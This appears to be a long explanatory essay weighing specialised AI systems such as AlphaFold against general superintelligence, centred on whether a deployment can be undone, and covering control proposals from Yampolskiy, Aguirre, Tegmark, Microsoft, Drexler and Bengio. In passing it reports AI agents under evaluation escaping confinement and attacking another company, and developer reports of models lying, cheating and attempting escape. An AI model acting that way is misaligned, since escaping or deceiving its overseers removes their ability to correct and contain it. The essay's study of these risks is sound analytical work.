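# Specialised superhuman AI versus general superintelligence: the argument from what can be undone

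## Specialised AI, general AI and what it means to undo a deployment

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins better than human experts can, and it does nothing else. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have also long wanted to build a single system that could do any intellectual work a person can, learn new kinds of work as it went, and act on its own. A system that far exceeded people at virtually all cognitive tasks would be a superintelligence.

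Some researchers, among them the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, argue that people should build specialised systems like AlphaFold and not superintelligence, because mistakes with specialised systems can be undone. If a protein predictor turns out to be faulty, biologists can stop using it and go back to measuring structures in the laboratory. These researchers say that nobody will be able to stop a faulty superintelligence. Their opponents disagree for quite different reasons. Part of the dispute is factual, about how much specialised systems can do, and part is about how much weight to give a mistake that nobody can correct.

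### How developers train a model

Almost all modern AI systems are neural networks, mathematical structures whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights rather than on a list of instructions that somebody wrote. Developers pick a task, define a score for doing it well, and run a procedure that adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the score. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives image recognition as an example. The network outputs a probability for each possible label, and the score depends on the probability of the correct label. The procedure shifts the weights to raise that probability, and repeats this a huge number of times. For the big general models of early 2025, Aguirre puts the total at about 10^25 to 10^26 arithmetic operations. Everyone on Earth, doing one calculation every five seconds nonstop, would need around a billion years to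 match it.

Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The weights are hard to interpret. In an interview of 1 September 2026 on the podcast The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy compared studying them to neuroscience, in that a researcher may find one cell that responds to faces and still know little about the network as a whole. Developers therefore learn what a model can do largely by trying it, and much of this debate depends on whether anyone can list the things to try.

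The score and the data together shape what a model can do. A network that learns only from proteins will predict proteins, but one that learns to predict a large fraction of all the good text ever written gains many other abilities, because that text contains the results of many kinds of work and predicting it well requires some ability at each. Aguirre thinks it is misleading to call language models narrow on the ground that they have a single training task, as some people do. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had many abilities that its trainers neither intended nor foresaw.

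### Four properties behind the word "narrow"

People tend to use the word "narrow" for several different properties. Aguirre distinguishes autonomy, generality and intelligence. Yampolskiy adds breadth of training data when he says that developers should pick a specific problem, such as protein folding, and should not train "on all the data". That gives four properties to keep apart. Breadth of tasks is the range of work a system can do. Level of skill is how well it does that work, and "superhuman" means better than the best human experts at the task. Agency is the degree to which the system pursues goals by choosing and taking actions itself. Breadth of training data is the range of material it learned from.

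| System | Breadth of tasks | Level of skill | Agency | Breadth of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Superhuman | Chooses every move towards a win; no actions off the board | Chess positions and games |
| Protein predictor | One kind of prediction | Superhuman | None; people decide what to do with the result | Protein sequences and known structures |
| Chatbot | Very wide | Uneven: expert in some fields, weak in others | Low; it answers when a user asks | Much of the world's written text, often images and sound too |
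| Autonomous research agent | Very wide | Uneven, with high peaks in mathematics and programming | High; it plans and carries out long series of steps | As for the chatbot, usually with extra training on long tasks |

The chess engine and the protein predictor are both narrow, but they differ in agency. A chess engine pursues a goal with every move, but it is harmless because it can only make chess moves. A narrow system can therefore be an agent, and a ban on agents would cover some systems that nobody worries about.

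The chatbot and the research agent also differ in agency, even though they may use the same underlying model. Developers can turn a language model into an agent by adding software that lets it search the web, run programs and feed its own results back to itself. The results can be impressive. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent AI work the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks. Some of this agency is added after training, and anyone who has the model's weights can add it.

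The last column is separate from the first because a company can restrict what a system does without restricting what it learned. Suppose an airline puts a general chatbot on its website and instructs it to discuss only bookings. The bot now has one task, but its weights still hold everything else it learned, and a persistent customer may get some of it out. AlphaFold's weights hold no such general knowledge. In this argument, a specialised system is one that its developers built for one task or domain, however skilled it is there. A general-purpose system can do many different tasks, including some that nobody built it for. The line between them is not sharp. Aguirre treats his categories as points on a continuous spectrum, and he classifies MuZero, a DeepMind system best known for playing games, as general-purpose AI and chess programs as narrow.

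### What counts as superintelligence

Definitions of superintelligence agree that it exceeds human ability but differ on how far. In Clearer Thinking's *Superintelligence and Consciousness* (2021), a podcast episode, Yampolskiy described an entity smarter than all humans in every domain, at once a better chess player, driver and scientist. Aguirre's definition is stricter. He calls a system that matches top experts at essentially every cognitive task "full" artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a system superintelligent only if it outperforms human experts even when they pool their expertise.

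Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind set an even higher bar for superintelligence. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat such a group on virtually any problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They explicitly exclude AlphaFold and the Go-playing system AlphaGo because each is superhuman in only one domain.

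The choice of definition settles some disputes that seem to be about evidence. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* reports that Musk made this announcement on 22 November 2026, amid excitement over a claim that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. Nobody had yet checked the proof, as Giella (2026) pointed out in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. Even a correct proof would be an achievement in only one field, and all three definitions require superiority in nearly every field.

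Still, the question is more pressing than it was when general AI was a distant hope. The leading systems of 2026 are general-purpose, and their developers speak openly of going further. Genewein and colleagues write that human-level AGI is now a concrete next-decade target for many of the largest AI organisations. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote in November that superintelligence "is arriving" and that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* covers his post at length. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and added that the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to get it. These companies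 have products to sell, so one can discount their forecasts somewhat. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, discounts such forecasts entirely, writing that nobody knows how to build such a machine or even whether it is possible. But Yampolskiy's argument, if sound, holds whether superintelligence is two years away or fifty, and the forecasts affect only how long people have to decide.

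### Deploying a system and undoing it

Deploying a model means loading its weights onto computers, connecting them to a source of inputs, and letting people or other programs act on the outputs. A developer can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download. If something goes wrong, the developer can shut down its own service within hours, but it cannot recall copies of the weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

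Software is in some respects very easy to undo. Genewein and colleagues observe that operators can halt a digital system for as long as they like and later restore it from a backup, and that no one can do either with a person or a government. They also observe that digital systems copy perfectly, memory included. Copying makes a deployment harder to undo, since an order to stop has to reach every copy.

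A deployment is reversible if people can withdraw it so that both the system and its harmful effects end, with tolerable effort and expense. Stopping a system and repairing what it did are separate tasks, and either can fail while the other succeeds. For example, a drug company might rely on a protein predictor with an undetected flaw. Switching the predictor off takes a minute. Finding out which projects rest on wrong structures, and redoing that work, may take a year, but the deployment is still reversible because the company can do this and nobody has come to lasting harm. If patients had died in a trial because of the flaw, the deployment would not have been reversible, even though the predictor would be just as easy to switch off. A deployment can also be irreversible when the system has done little damage so far, if it has spread copies of itself to machines that its owners cannot find.

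"Tolerable cost" is a matter of judgement, and it changes over time. A hospital can drop a diagnostic system it adopted last month, but dropping the same system is much harder once the hospital has let its specialists go. In 2021, Yampolskiy described an extreme case in which people come to trust a superintelligent adviser so much that they let it decide for them, and he said that this "may be a one-way change". In his example, people hand over power willingly, without any malfunction, and later discover that they cannot take it back.

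Yampolskiy now adds that deciding at deployment may be too late. Developers used to test a system and then decide whether to release it, but a system capable enough to escape could do so during the test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke out of their confinement and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy called the incident evidence for his prediction, published in 2012, that AI would escape from any confinement. The incident shows that a test can cause harm outside the laboratory. It is much weaker evidence that such an escape is irreversible, because OpenAI was able to act against the agents once it found out.

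### The argument in premises

With these terms in place the argument is short.

1. People can test a specialised system before they release it, and withdraw it if it does harm.
2. People could do neither with a general superintelligence.
3. Specialised systems can supply most of the benefits that people want from AI.
4. So people should build specialised systems and should not build a general superintelligence.

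Yampolskiy supports the claim about testing with the example of a tool that schedules flights. Its possible errors are easy to foresee, such as picking a departure after the date the traveller has to arrive, so a tester can list them and check each one. Nobody can write such a list for a system that does new physics. Aguirre makes much the same point about chess programs, which make moves no human could predict but only ever play chess. With a general-purpose system, even the kind of behaviour is unpredictable. On benefits, Yampolskiy answers that a developer can pick one of the many diseases and build a tool for it.

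The conclusion does not quite follow without the further value judgement that avoiding an irreversible loss is worth giving up whatever benefits only a superintelligence could bring. It also leaves out everything between AlphaFold and superintelligence, including today's chatbots and agents. The argument's supporters disagree about this middle ground. Yampolskiy wants to stop training AI on all available data and to ban general superintelligence permanently. Aguirre is more permissive. The "Tool AI" he favours can include general-purpose systems of roughly human ability, provided that people keep them under control. He wants to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, but allows that humanity might deliberately choose to build something more powerful later, once it understands how to do so safely.

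People who would limit an AI's agency but not its generality deny premise 2. They think a system could be superhuman in every domain and still be safe to switch off, as long as it only answered questions and had no goals of its own. Yampolskiy objected in 2021 that people can easily turn information into action, so giving only answers does not by itself make a system safe.

OpenAI's position also conflicts with premise 2, though less directly. The company grants that something vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could rise as safety techniques improve. It also wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. This approach relies on people recognising the point of no return before they reach it.

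Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI that premise 2 depends on. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they class AI with electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. If they are right, a ban on superintelligence guards against something that is not coming, and may distract from the harms AI will cause.

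Premise 3 also has opponents. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, a Common Dreams article broadly hostile to the industry, reports that AI's proponents hope superintelligent systems will cure diseases, end scarcity and make discoveries that would otherwise take centuries. Anyone who thinks only a superintelligence could do these things must count the lives lost in the meantime as a harm of the ban.

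These rivals all want specialised systems too, so they have little reason to attack premise 1, but it may be less secure than their agreement suggests. Testers can check a flight scheduler against a list of known errors. A system that designs new molecules is just as specialised, but it could help someone make something that might go on doing harm long after the owners had switched the system off.

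## The case for specialised systems and against general superintelligence

Yampolskiy proposes an alternative to superintelligence in which each model does one job and a person decides when to use it and what to do with its answers. On the podcast Triggernometry in April 2026 (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026), he cited protein folding as proof that this works. A narrow system solved an important problem in medicine, its builders won Nobel Prizes, and Google made money.

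He does not think people would give up much by forgoing general systems. On The Great Simplification, he said that narrow systems would bring all the economic and scientific benefits. General systems would add free labour, mental and physical, which he loosely valued on Triggernometry at $10 trillion a year. He suspects that companies build general systems because they want this money and power. A company that stopped alone would lose its place to a competitor, so he wants the United States and China to press all the leading laboratories to stop together. He thinks the ban has to be permanent because neither time nor money can make the problem solvable.

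He has two arguments for this, one about testing and one about permanent control. The argument about testing holds up better.

Testers can list the edge cases of Yampolskiy's flight scheduler, meaning the unusual inputs at the limits of what the tool has to handle, but not those of a system that does new science. He adds that testing general models does little good even when it finds something. Developers' own reports describe models lying, cheating and trying to escape, he says, and the developers release them anyway. (He also says that every report shows the model failing all the tests, which is an exaggeration.)

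### AlphaFold 2 as the model case

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the protein example. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. Measuring the shape is much harder, because they have to crystallise the protein and fire X-rays at it, or freeze it and photograph it with an electron microscope. One structure can take months or years.

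AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a prediction contest in 2020 and described in *Nature* in 2021, predicts the three-dimensional positions of a protein's atoms from the order of its amino acids. It begins by searching databases for similar proteins in other organisms and lining up their sequences in a table. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes together with a compensating mutation in the other. Positions in the table that change together across many species are therefore probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain.

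The neural network has two main parts. One, the Evoformer, is a stack of 48 processing blocks that passes information back and forth between the table of sequences and a second table, which has an entry for every pair of positions in the protein. The other, the structure module, turns these entries into a shape by moving and rotating each amino acid as if it were a small rigid piece. The system then feeds its result back in and repeats the process three times to refine it. The network has about 93 million weights, far fewer than a large language model.

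DeepMind trained the system on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of about 170,000 structures measured by laboratories. The training score depended mainly on how far the predicted atoms lay from the measured ones. An early version also predicted the shapes of about 350,000 unmeasured proteins, and DeepMind trained the final version partly on the predictions that the early version had rated as high-confidence. Training took about eleven days on 128 of Google's specialised processor cores.

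The contest was CASP14, the fourteenth round of a competition that researchers have held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, and give the entrants only the sequences, so nobody can look up the answers. They score each prediction from 0 to 100, roughly according to the percentage of amino acids that lie close to their measured positions. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, has said that people informally treat a score of about 90 as competitive with laboratory methods. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. Its typical error along the backbone of the chain was 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, and the next best entrant's was 2.8. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

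In July 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database with about 350,000 predicted protein structures. A year later it held more than 200 million, covering nearly every protein that scientists had catalogued. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures.

Several features make AlphaFold 2 easy to check. It can only predict the shapes of proteins, whatever a user enters. Each prediction includes a confidence score from 0 to 100 for every amino acid, and biologists know to distrust the parts that score low. When DeepMind ran the system on nearly all human proteins, only 58 percent of the amino acids scored above 70. Low scores often mark stretches of a protein that have no fixed shape. A laboratory that doubts a prediction can measure the protein independently of AlphaFold.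 The system also takes no action on its predictions, so a wrong structure has no effect until a person decides to rely on it.

AlphaFold does not quite fit Yampolskiy's account of testing, because nobody can list its edge cases. A chain of only 100 amino acids can have any of 20^100 sequences, or about 10^130, and testers can try almost none of them. But they can list the kinds of failure. The system can put atoms in the wrong place or assign too much confidence to a prediction, and those are nearly all the ways the output itself can go wrong. Testers also don't need to understand the network, whose weights are about as hard to interpret as a chatbot's. A better version of the argument is that people can test a system if they know in advance what a wrong answer would look like and have some independent way to find one.

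### From one protein predictor to other specialised systems

AlphaFold shows that a system can be superhuman and still be easy to check and to switch off, which is evidence against the view that danger grows with skill alone. But it is only one example, and Yampolskiy picked it because it went well. Other specialised systems may lack the features that made AlphaFold easy to check.

The algorithms that choose what people see on social media are a good example, and one given by a supporter of specialised AI. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) told US senators that companies had built these systems to hold users' attention, and had ended up promoting polarisation and fabricated news. A recommender system is as specialised as AlphaFold, and its output is always a ranked list of posts. But there is no laboratory measurement of the correct ranking,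 and the harm, if Tegmark is right, came from billions of acceptable-looking rankings over many years. Researchers still disagree about how much of it the algorithms caused, which counts against the idea that testing will reveal a specialised system's faults.

Yampolskiy makes a similar remark about Facebook, which he says began as a way to meet women on campus and went on to destroy democracy. He uses it to show how unpredictable technology is, and he thinks AI agents are much worse because they can do harm without a malicious human. But the remark also counts against relying on tests of narrow tools.

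Systems that design things raise a different problem. The other half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to David Baker, for designing proteins that do not exist in nature. A tool that proposes new proteins could add something harmful to the world if the wrong person is using it, whereas a tool that predicts the shape of an existing protein can only be right or wrong about it. Yampolskiy asks how anyone could guarantee that the inventions of a general scientific system would be harmless, and the same question applies to a specialised system that invents molecules.

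Other specialised systems act without waiting for a person. Software that balances an electricity grid does only one task, but an error can black out a city before an operator has read the alarm. Tegmark seems to accept this, since he asked the senators to require independent audits and licences for narrow AI in high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, as well as for highly capable general systems.

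AlphaFold's safety therefore does not show that specialised superhuman systems are safe in general. Supporters can make a more careful claim, that people should build specialised systems with fixed outputs, independent checks and a person who decides whether to act on the answer. This seems right, but it covers fewer systems than the word "specialised" suggests. However, none of these examples involves a system that resists correction. A company can change its recommender algorithm whenever it wants to, and the comparison with superintelligence still strongly favours the specialised system.

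### Software that may never fail

Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligence for ever would take a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. It would have to work without ever failing, however capable the AI became, whatever the AI learned later, and whoever attacked the system.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) break the argument into its premises. They used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, without judging whether it was sound. In their reconstruction, Yampolskiy argues that AI systems will keep improving, will eventually modify themselves, and will meet malevolent people. He compares guaranteeing their safety to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically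 that a program has some property, can approach certainty but never reach it. It is especially weak for a system that modifies itself, because such a system can store parts of its code outside itself, where the proof does not apply. He also argues that where extinction is possible, there is no second chance. Koçak and her colleagues add the premise, which he left unstated, that nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely.

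That last premise is true of all complex software. Airliners, banks and hospitals run on programs that contain faults, and AlphaFold presumably contains some too. If the lack of a perfect guarantee were a reason to ban something, people would have to ban nearly everything with a computer in it. Yampolskiy reports that some colleagues ask why he even talks about this, since everyone knows there is no safe software. He takes them to be agreeing with him, but they could equally be pointing out that his argument would also justify banning ordinary software.

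Yampolskiy argues that most faults are survivable. When software brings down an airliner, investigators find the fault and the manufacturer corrects it in the rest of the fleet. He says people can also recover from mistakes in cybersecurity. He points out that nobody has ever made a safe human either, since employees steal data and spouses cheat. But people are roughly equal in power, so a group can restrain one dangerous person. He thinks this would no longer hold for something a million times smarter.

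This saves the argument from absurdity, but makes it depend almost entirely on the claim that one failure would be final, which his opponents deny. The impossibility of perfect software now adds little support, since it applies equally to systems that nobody wants to ban. Koçak and colleagues compare him with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, as they have in the past, and people's own AI assistants to filter out other AI systems' attempts to manipulate them. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what the technology can do at present, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

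Even if one failure would be final, failure need not be nearly certain. If the chance of a final failure is the same number *p* every year, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of getting through a century is then about 37 percent if *p* is 1 percent, and about 90 percent if *p* is 0.1 percent. Any constant risk leads to disaster over a long enough time, which is why the comparison with perpetual motion is attractive. But the risk need not be constant. If it were 1 percent in the first year and halved every year after that, the chance of ever failing would be only about 2 percent, even though no year would be free of risk.

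Yampolskiy would presumably reply that the risk will grow because the systems will keep getting smarter. He may be right, but that is a forecast about AI, whereas perpetual motion is impossible because of a law of physics. His estimate that the chance of extinction is above 99 percent adds no evidence that control is impossible. He explained on The Great Simplification that he uses the number only to express that impossibility and does not derive it from the properties of any model.

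A better, more modest argument is that nobody can currently give a believable value for *p*, and that the loss would be total if the value turned out to be too high. Yampolskiy comes close to saying this when he complains that no company has produced a paper, a patent or even a good blog post on how to control a superintelligence. The modest argument supports a ban until somebody can give a believable value, but not a permanent ban.

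### Aguirre's triple intersection

Aguirre wants people to keep AI under what he calls meaningful human control, which has two parts. People should make the key decisions themselves, and any system that acts independently should come with guaranteed limits on what it can do. He defines a guarantee as a probability that the limits will hold and a reason to believe that probability. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already calculate and publish similar figures, such as the average time between failures.

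Aguirre also gives a more detailed account than Yampolskiy of which systems to worry about. He pictures autonomy, generality and intelligence as three overlapping circles, with the danger where all three meet. At present, he writes, only humans have all three. The combination makes people so effective, and it would also let digital systems replace them wholesale.

The combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence matters more than any one of them because a system that lacks one is easier to control. If it has no autonomy, a person still has to act on its advice and can decline to. If it has no generality, it may be brilliant at chemistry but unable to persuade its operators or break into computers. If it is not very intelligent, people can usually outwit it.

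In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep The Future Human on what to build instead, Aguirre grades systems by how many of the properties they combine.

| Properties combined | Examples | What Aguirre recommends |
|---|---|---|
| One | An auction-bidding bot (autonomy); a small language model (generality); the Go program AlphaGo (intelligence) | Build them; these are the least problematic |
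| Two | A highly capable general "oracle" that only answers questions (generality and intelligence) | Build them, with major efforts to manage the higher risk |
| Three | Full AGI and superintelligence | Do not build them; take enormous care with anything that comes close |

Counting these properties is inexact, because each comes in degrees and somebody has to decide how much is enough. Aguirre puts AlphaGo in the lowest grade, as capable but narrow and very controllable. But elsewhere in the essay he calls programs that beat everyone at Go, chess and poker narrow superhuman agents, which seems to give them autonomy as well. A regulator using this scheme would soon get into arguments about borderline systems.

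The scheme rightly does not treat every specialised system as safe. Aguirre says that being a tool does not make a system inherently safe, only not inherently unsafe. He compares a chainsaw, which can take off a leg but has no plans of its own, with a pet tiger. He answers "a clear...maybe" to the question of whether people can manage tools about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025.

Aguirre would also allow developers to connect many components, some of them AI models and some ordinary software, if people can follow what passes between them. Yampolskiy's proposal of one model for one job leaves this option out. No single component would be close to AGI, but the whole system could be highly general and highly capable. It would avoid many of the limits of specialised systems, but it would also recreate much of what Aguirre wants to prevent, so its safety would depend entirely on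 the controls. He hopes that developers will eventually prove mathematically that a system has certain properties, such as that a human can shut it down. He admits that this works today only for quite short programs and simple properties, and Yampolskiy's doubts about formal verification also apply.

Aguirre would enforce the boundary partly by capping the computing power that developers may use. He is also more open than Yampolskiy about the main drawback, which is that cures for all diseases would take longer to arrive. He considers this a real loss but thinks the delay is worthwhile, because people can still build AGI after waiting but may not get another chance if they rush.

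### Tegmark's three categories

Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, offered the senators a simpler division in October 2023. It ran from narrow systems, through controllable general-purpose systems, to superintelligence, which he calls uncontrollable. The systems in the middle group do a wide range of tasks about as well as the brightest people, and perhaps better in some fields. Citing unnamed experts, he argued that narrow and controllable general-purpose systems could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had so far thought of, with several decades of accelerating growth. He was talking about the AI of 2023, when GPT-4 was new, and said that nobody needed more powerful systems to get these benefits.

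Tegmark's last category is weak because it uses a definition to settle the main question in dispute, which is whether people could control a system that far exceeds them at everything. He says such a system "by definition" cannot be understood or effectively controlled. His categories also leave out autonomy. A vastly superhuman system that only answered questions would count as uncontrollable because of its skill alone, while a system of human ability that ran as a million cooperating agents would seem to count as controllable.

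Tegmark wants developers to prove that a highly capable general system is suitable before they deploy it, and he would grant no licence for an uncontrollable one "at least until we can be absolutely certain" of the safeguards. This is written as a conditional ban, like Aguirre's, but it would be permanent if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can ever be absolutely certain about complex software. Aguirre's demand for a probability is easier to meet, at least in principle.

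### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Microsoft has adopted much of this language. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) announced a new team at Microsoft AI, the division he runs, to build what he calls humanist superintelligence. He describes it as a series of systems that focus on particular problems, tend to be domain-specific, and have limited autonomy.

Suleyman's reasons are close to Yampolskiy's. He argues that a superintelligence that kept improving itself would have to be contained "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity", and that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. He says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how this could work. When he announced the team, he also told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy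 suicide mission". In January 2026 he went further and argued that containment has to come before alignment, because he thinks alignment without enforceable limits amounts to asking a system nicely. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control* (2026) explains that by containment he means being able to set limits on a system and enforce them, and by alignment he means getting it to share human values.

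Suleyman's main example of a specialised system is MAI-DxO, which diagnoses difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. By his account it got 85 percent right, while human doctors got about 20 percent at best. The doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books, so the gap would probably be smaller in a real hospital. More important for this debate, MAI-DxO, unlike AlphaFold, is software that directs general-purpose language models through the steps of a diagnosis. Its task is narrow, but those models learned from a large share of everything people have written, so Yampolskiy's rule against training on all the data would exclude them.

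Microsoft's other plans are even harder to call specialised. Besides medicine and clean energy, Suleyman promises a personal AI companion for everyone who wants one, to help them learn, get things done and feel supported. Such a companion would be a general-purpose system. Outlook Business' *Microsoft May Launch Its Own AI Model This Year* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office workers within 12 to 18 months. This forecast fits badly with his 2025 essay, in which he promised AI that supports human roles and does not take them away. It also sounds a lot like the general replacement for human labour that Yampolskiy wants to prevent.

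Microsoft does not propose to use less computing power either. At the company's 2026 Build conference, covered in TechRadar's *‘We need an AI that places humanity first’* (2026), Suleyman introduced seven new models, including Microsoft's first reasoning model. He predicted that the computing power behind leading models would grow another thousandfold within a few years. Aguirre proposes a legal cap on this growth.

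The largest difference is that Microsoft does not ask for a ban. Suleyman admits that companies with less safe designs may be able to move faster than his, and he calls for coordination among companies and governments, but he does not say what they should agree to. In September 2026 his division published a 37-page draft code of conduct on keeping humans in control of superintelligence. According to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026), it is meant to guide the company's own models from 2027. Microsoft can rewrite this code whenever it likes, and it has commercial reasons to keep up with its competitors. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted the humanist superintelligence initiative as a sign that the company meant to catch up in the race to AGI.

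Suleyman's definition limited both the range of a system's tasks and its autonomy. The plan includes a universal companion and general language models, so little remains of the limit on tasks, and the safety of the approach has to come mostly from the limit on autonomy. It is hard to tell how strict that limit will be. Microsoft Discovery, a research platform that became generally available in 2026, already uses AI agents to generate and test hypotheses in a continuous loop, although people decide when to deploy the agents.

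## The case for limiting agency instead of generality

Microsoft's plan relies mostly on limiting autonomy, and some researchers think that is the right thing to limit. In their view, AI becomes dangerous when it pursues goals by acting in the world, and a system that takes no actions can safely cover every subject.

### Tools and oracles

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave this idea its best-known early form in 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, he explained why he would not recommend donations to an organisation that studied the dangers of superintelligence. One of his objections was that the organisation overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Both work out which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays the result and leaves the decision to the user. His example was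 Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could but does not drive the car. He thought a very general AI could work the same way.

A driver can quickly judge a route, though, because everyone knows what a good route is. A plan to end an epidemic might have thousands of steps, and whoever approved it would rely on the system's own summary of what those steps would do.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined question-answering oracles, which are closely related to tools. He pointed out that even an untrustworthy oracle could be useful, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check, as with many problems in mathematics. But he doubted that calling a system a tool settles how it will behave. A program that searches widely enough for a solution may find one that its users never intended, and if it also plans how to search, it begins to resemble an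 agent. He also worried that even an honest oracle would give its owners enormous power.

### Drexler's specialists and services

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2015) proposes a way to get safe tools out of an AI that nobody understands. He assumes that AI can already improve itself without limit, that its workings are opaque, and that people will use it whatever the risk.

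Developers first have this AI write the smallest program that can still learn almost anything, given suitable lessons, where size is measured by minimum description length (MDL), or how compactly something can be written down. Making the program smaller removes whatever it could learn later. Vocabulary is the clearest example, because nobody can deduce the words of Chinese from first principles, and a dictionary takes up a lot of space. It would also remove plans for acting in the world, since a specific plan has to contain facts about the world.

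Developers then copy this nearly empty learner and teach each copy one subject, controlling everything it studies. They can also restart a copy from a saved state after each job, so that it keeps nothing from the last one. Drexler imagines a superhuman theorem prover, or a system that designs hypersonic aircraft but knows nothing about language or politics. Developers then link the specialists into larger systems, which Drexler warns can be risky even when their components are safe.

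This design limits what each part knows, as Yampolskiy would, but it uses an open-ended, self-improving AI to make the parts, which Yampolskiy would forbid. If that AI had plans of its own, it might hide them in the code that does useful work. Drexler replies that a compact rewrite would discard needless complexity even if nobody understood it. Because the suspect AI would be doing the rewriting, he would also go back to an early saved version that had caused no problems.

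In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) relaxes the restriction on knowledge. He now describes advanced AI as a growing set of services, including the development of new services. Agents are one kind of product among many, and progress does not depend on them. He gives translation as an example of a service that could be superhuman and safe. A translator translates better if it knows a lot about the world, but its job is still only to translate.

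Drexler also addresses the fear that a superhuman adviser would manipulate its clients. If developers score advice by its results, they reward persuasion, because a plan only helps if the client adopts it. They could instead score each plan on the assumption that the client carries it out, so that persuasiveness doesn't raise the score. Drexler grants that competition may still favour AI with appealing messages, and that AI services could help bad actors or make dangerous agents easier to build.

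### How Scientist AI is meant to work

The most detailed proposal comes from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without trying to change it.

They divide agency into three parts, much as Aguirre does with his triple intersection. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness means favouring some outcomes over others. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it. They argue that a dangerous agent needs all three, so removing any one should prevent most ways of losing control. Specialised systems have limited intelligence in this sense. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would have very few affordances because it could only output probabilities.

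One component, the world model, generates theories that could explain a fixed body of data. Each theory is a set of statements about what causes what. The system weights the theories by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

Short theories that predict the data well get the most weight. A theory that is ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the weight.

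The other component, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories. Suppose a chemist asks whether a new compound will poison fish. One theory, with a weight of 70 percent, puts the chance at 1 percent, and another, with a weight of 30 percent, puts it at 50 percent. The average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 50, or 15.7 percent. Using only the likelier theory would give 1 percent. No computer can list every theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the average, partly from imaginary cases that the world model generates. Bengio and his colleagues compare this with Go, where the rules are short but strong play takes a large network, which can learn by playing against itself.

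A chatbot learns to imitate human writing and may pick up human aims in the process. Scientist AI would instead record only that a certain person wrote a certain sentence, and would estimate separately whether the sentence was true. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company announces that its product is safe, and the system learns only that the company made the announcement.

The system would keep no memory between questions, so it would have nowhere to store a lasting plan. Its training would depend only on fixed data, whereas developers train chatbots partly by rewarding replies that people like. For scientific work, it would suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between the leading theories, and people would carry them out.

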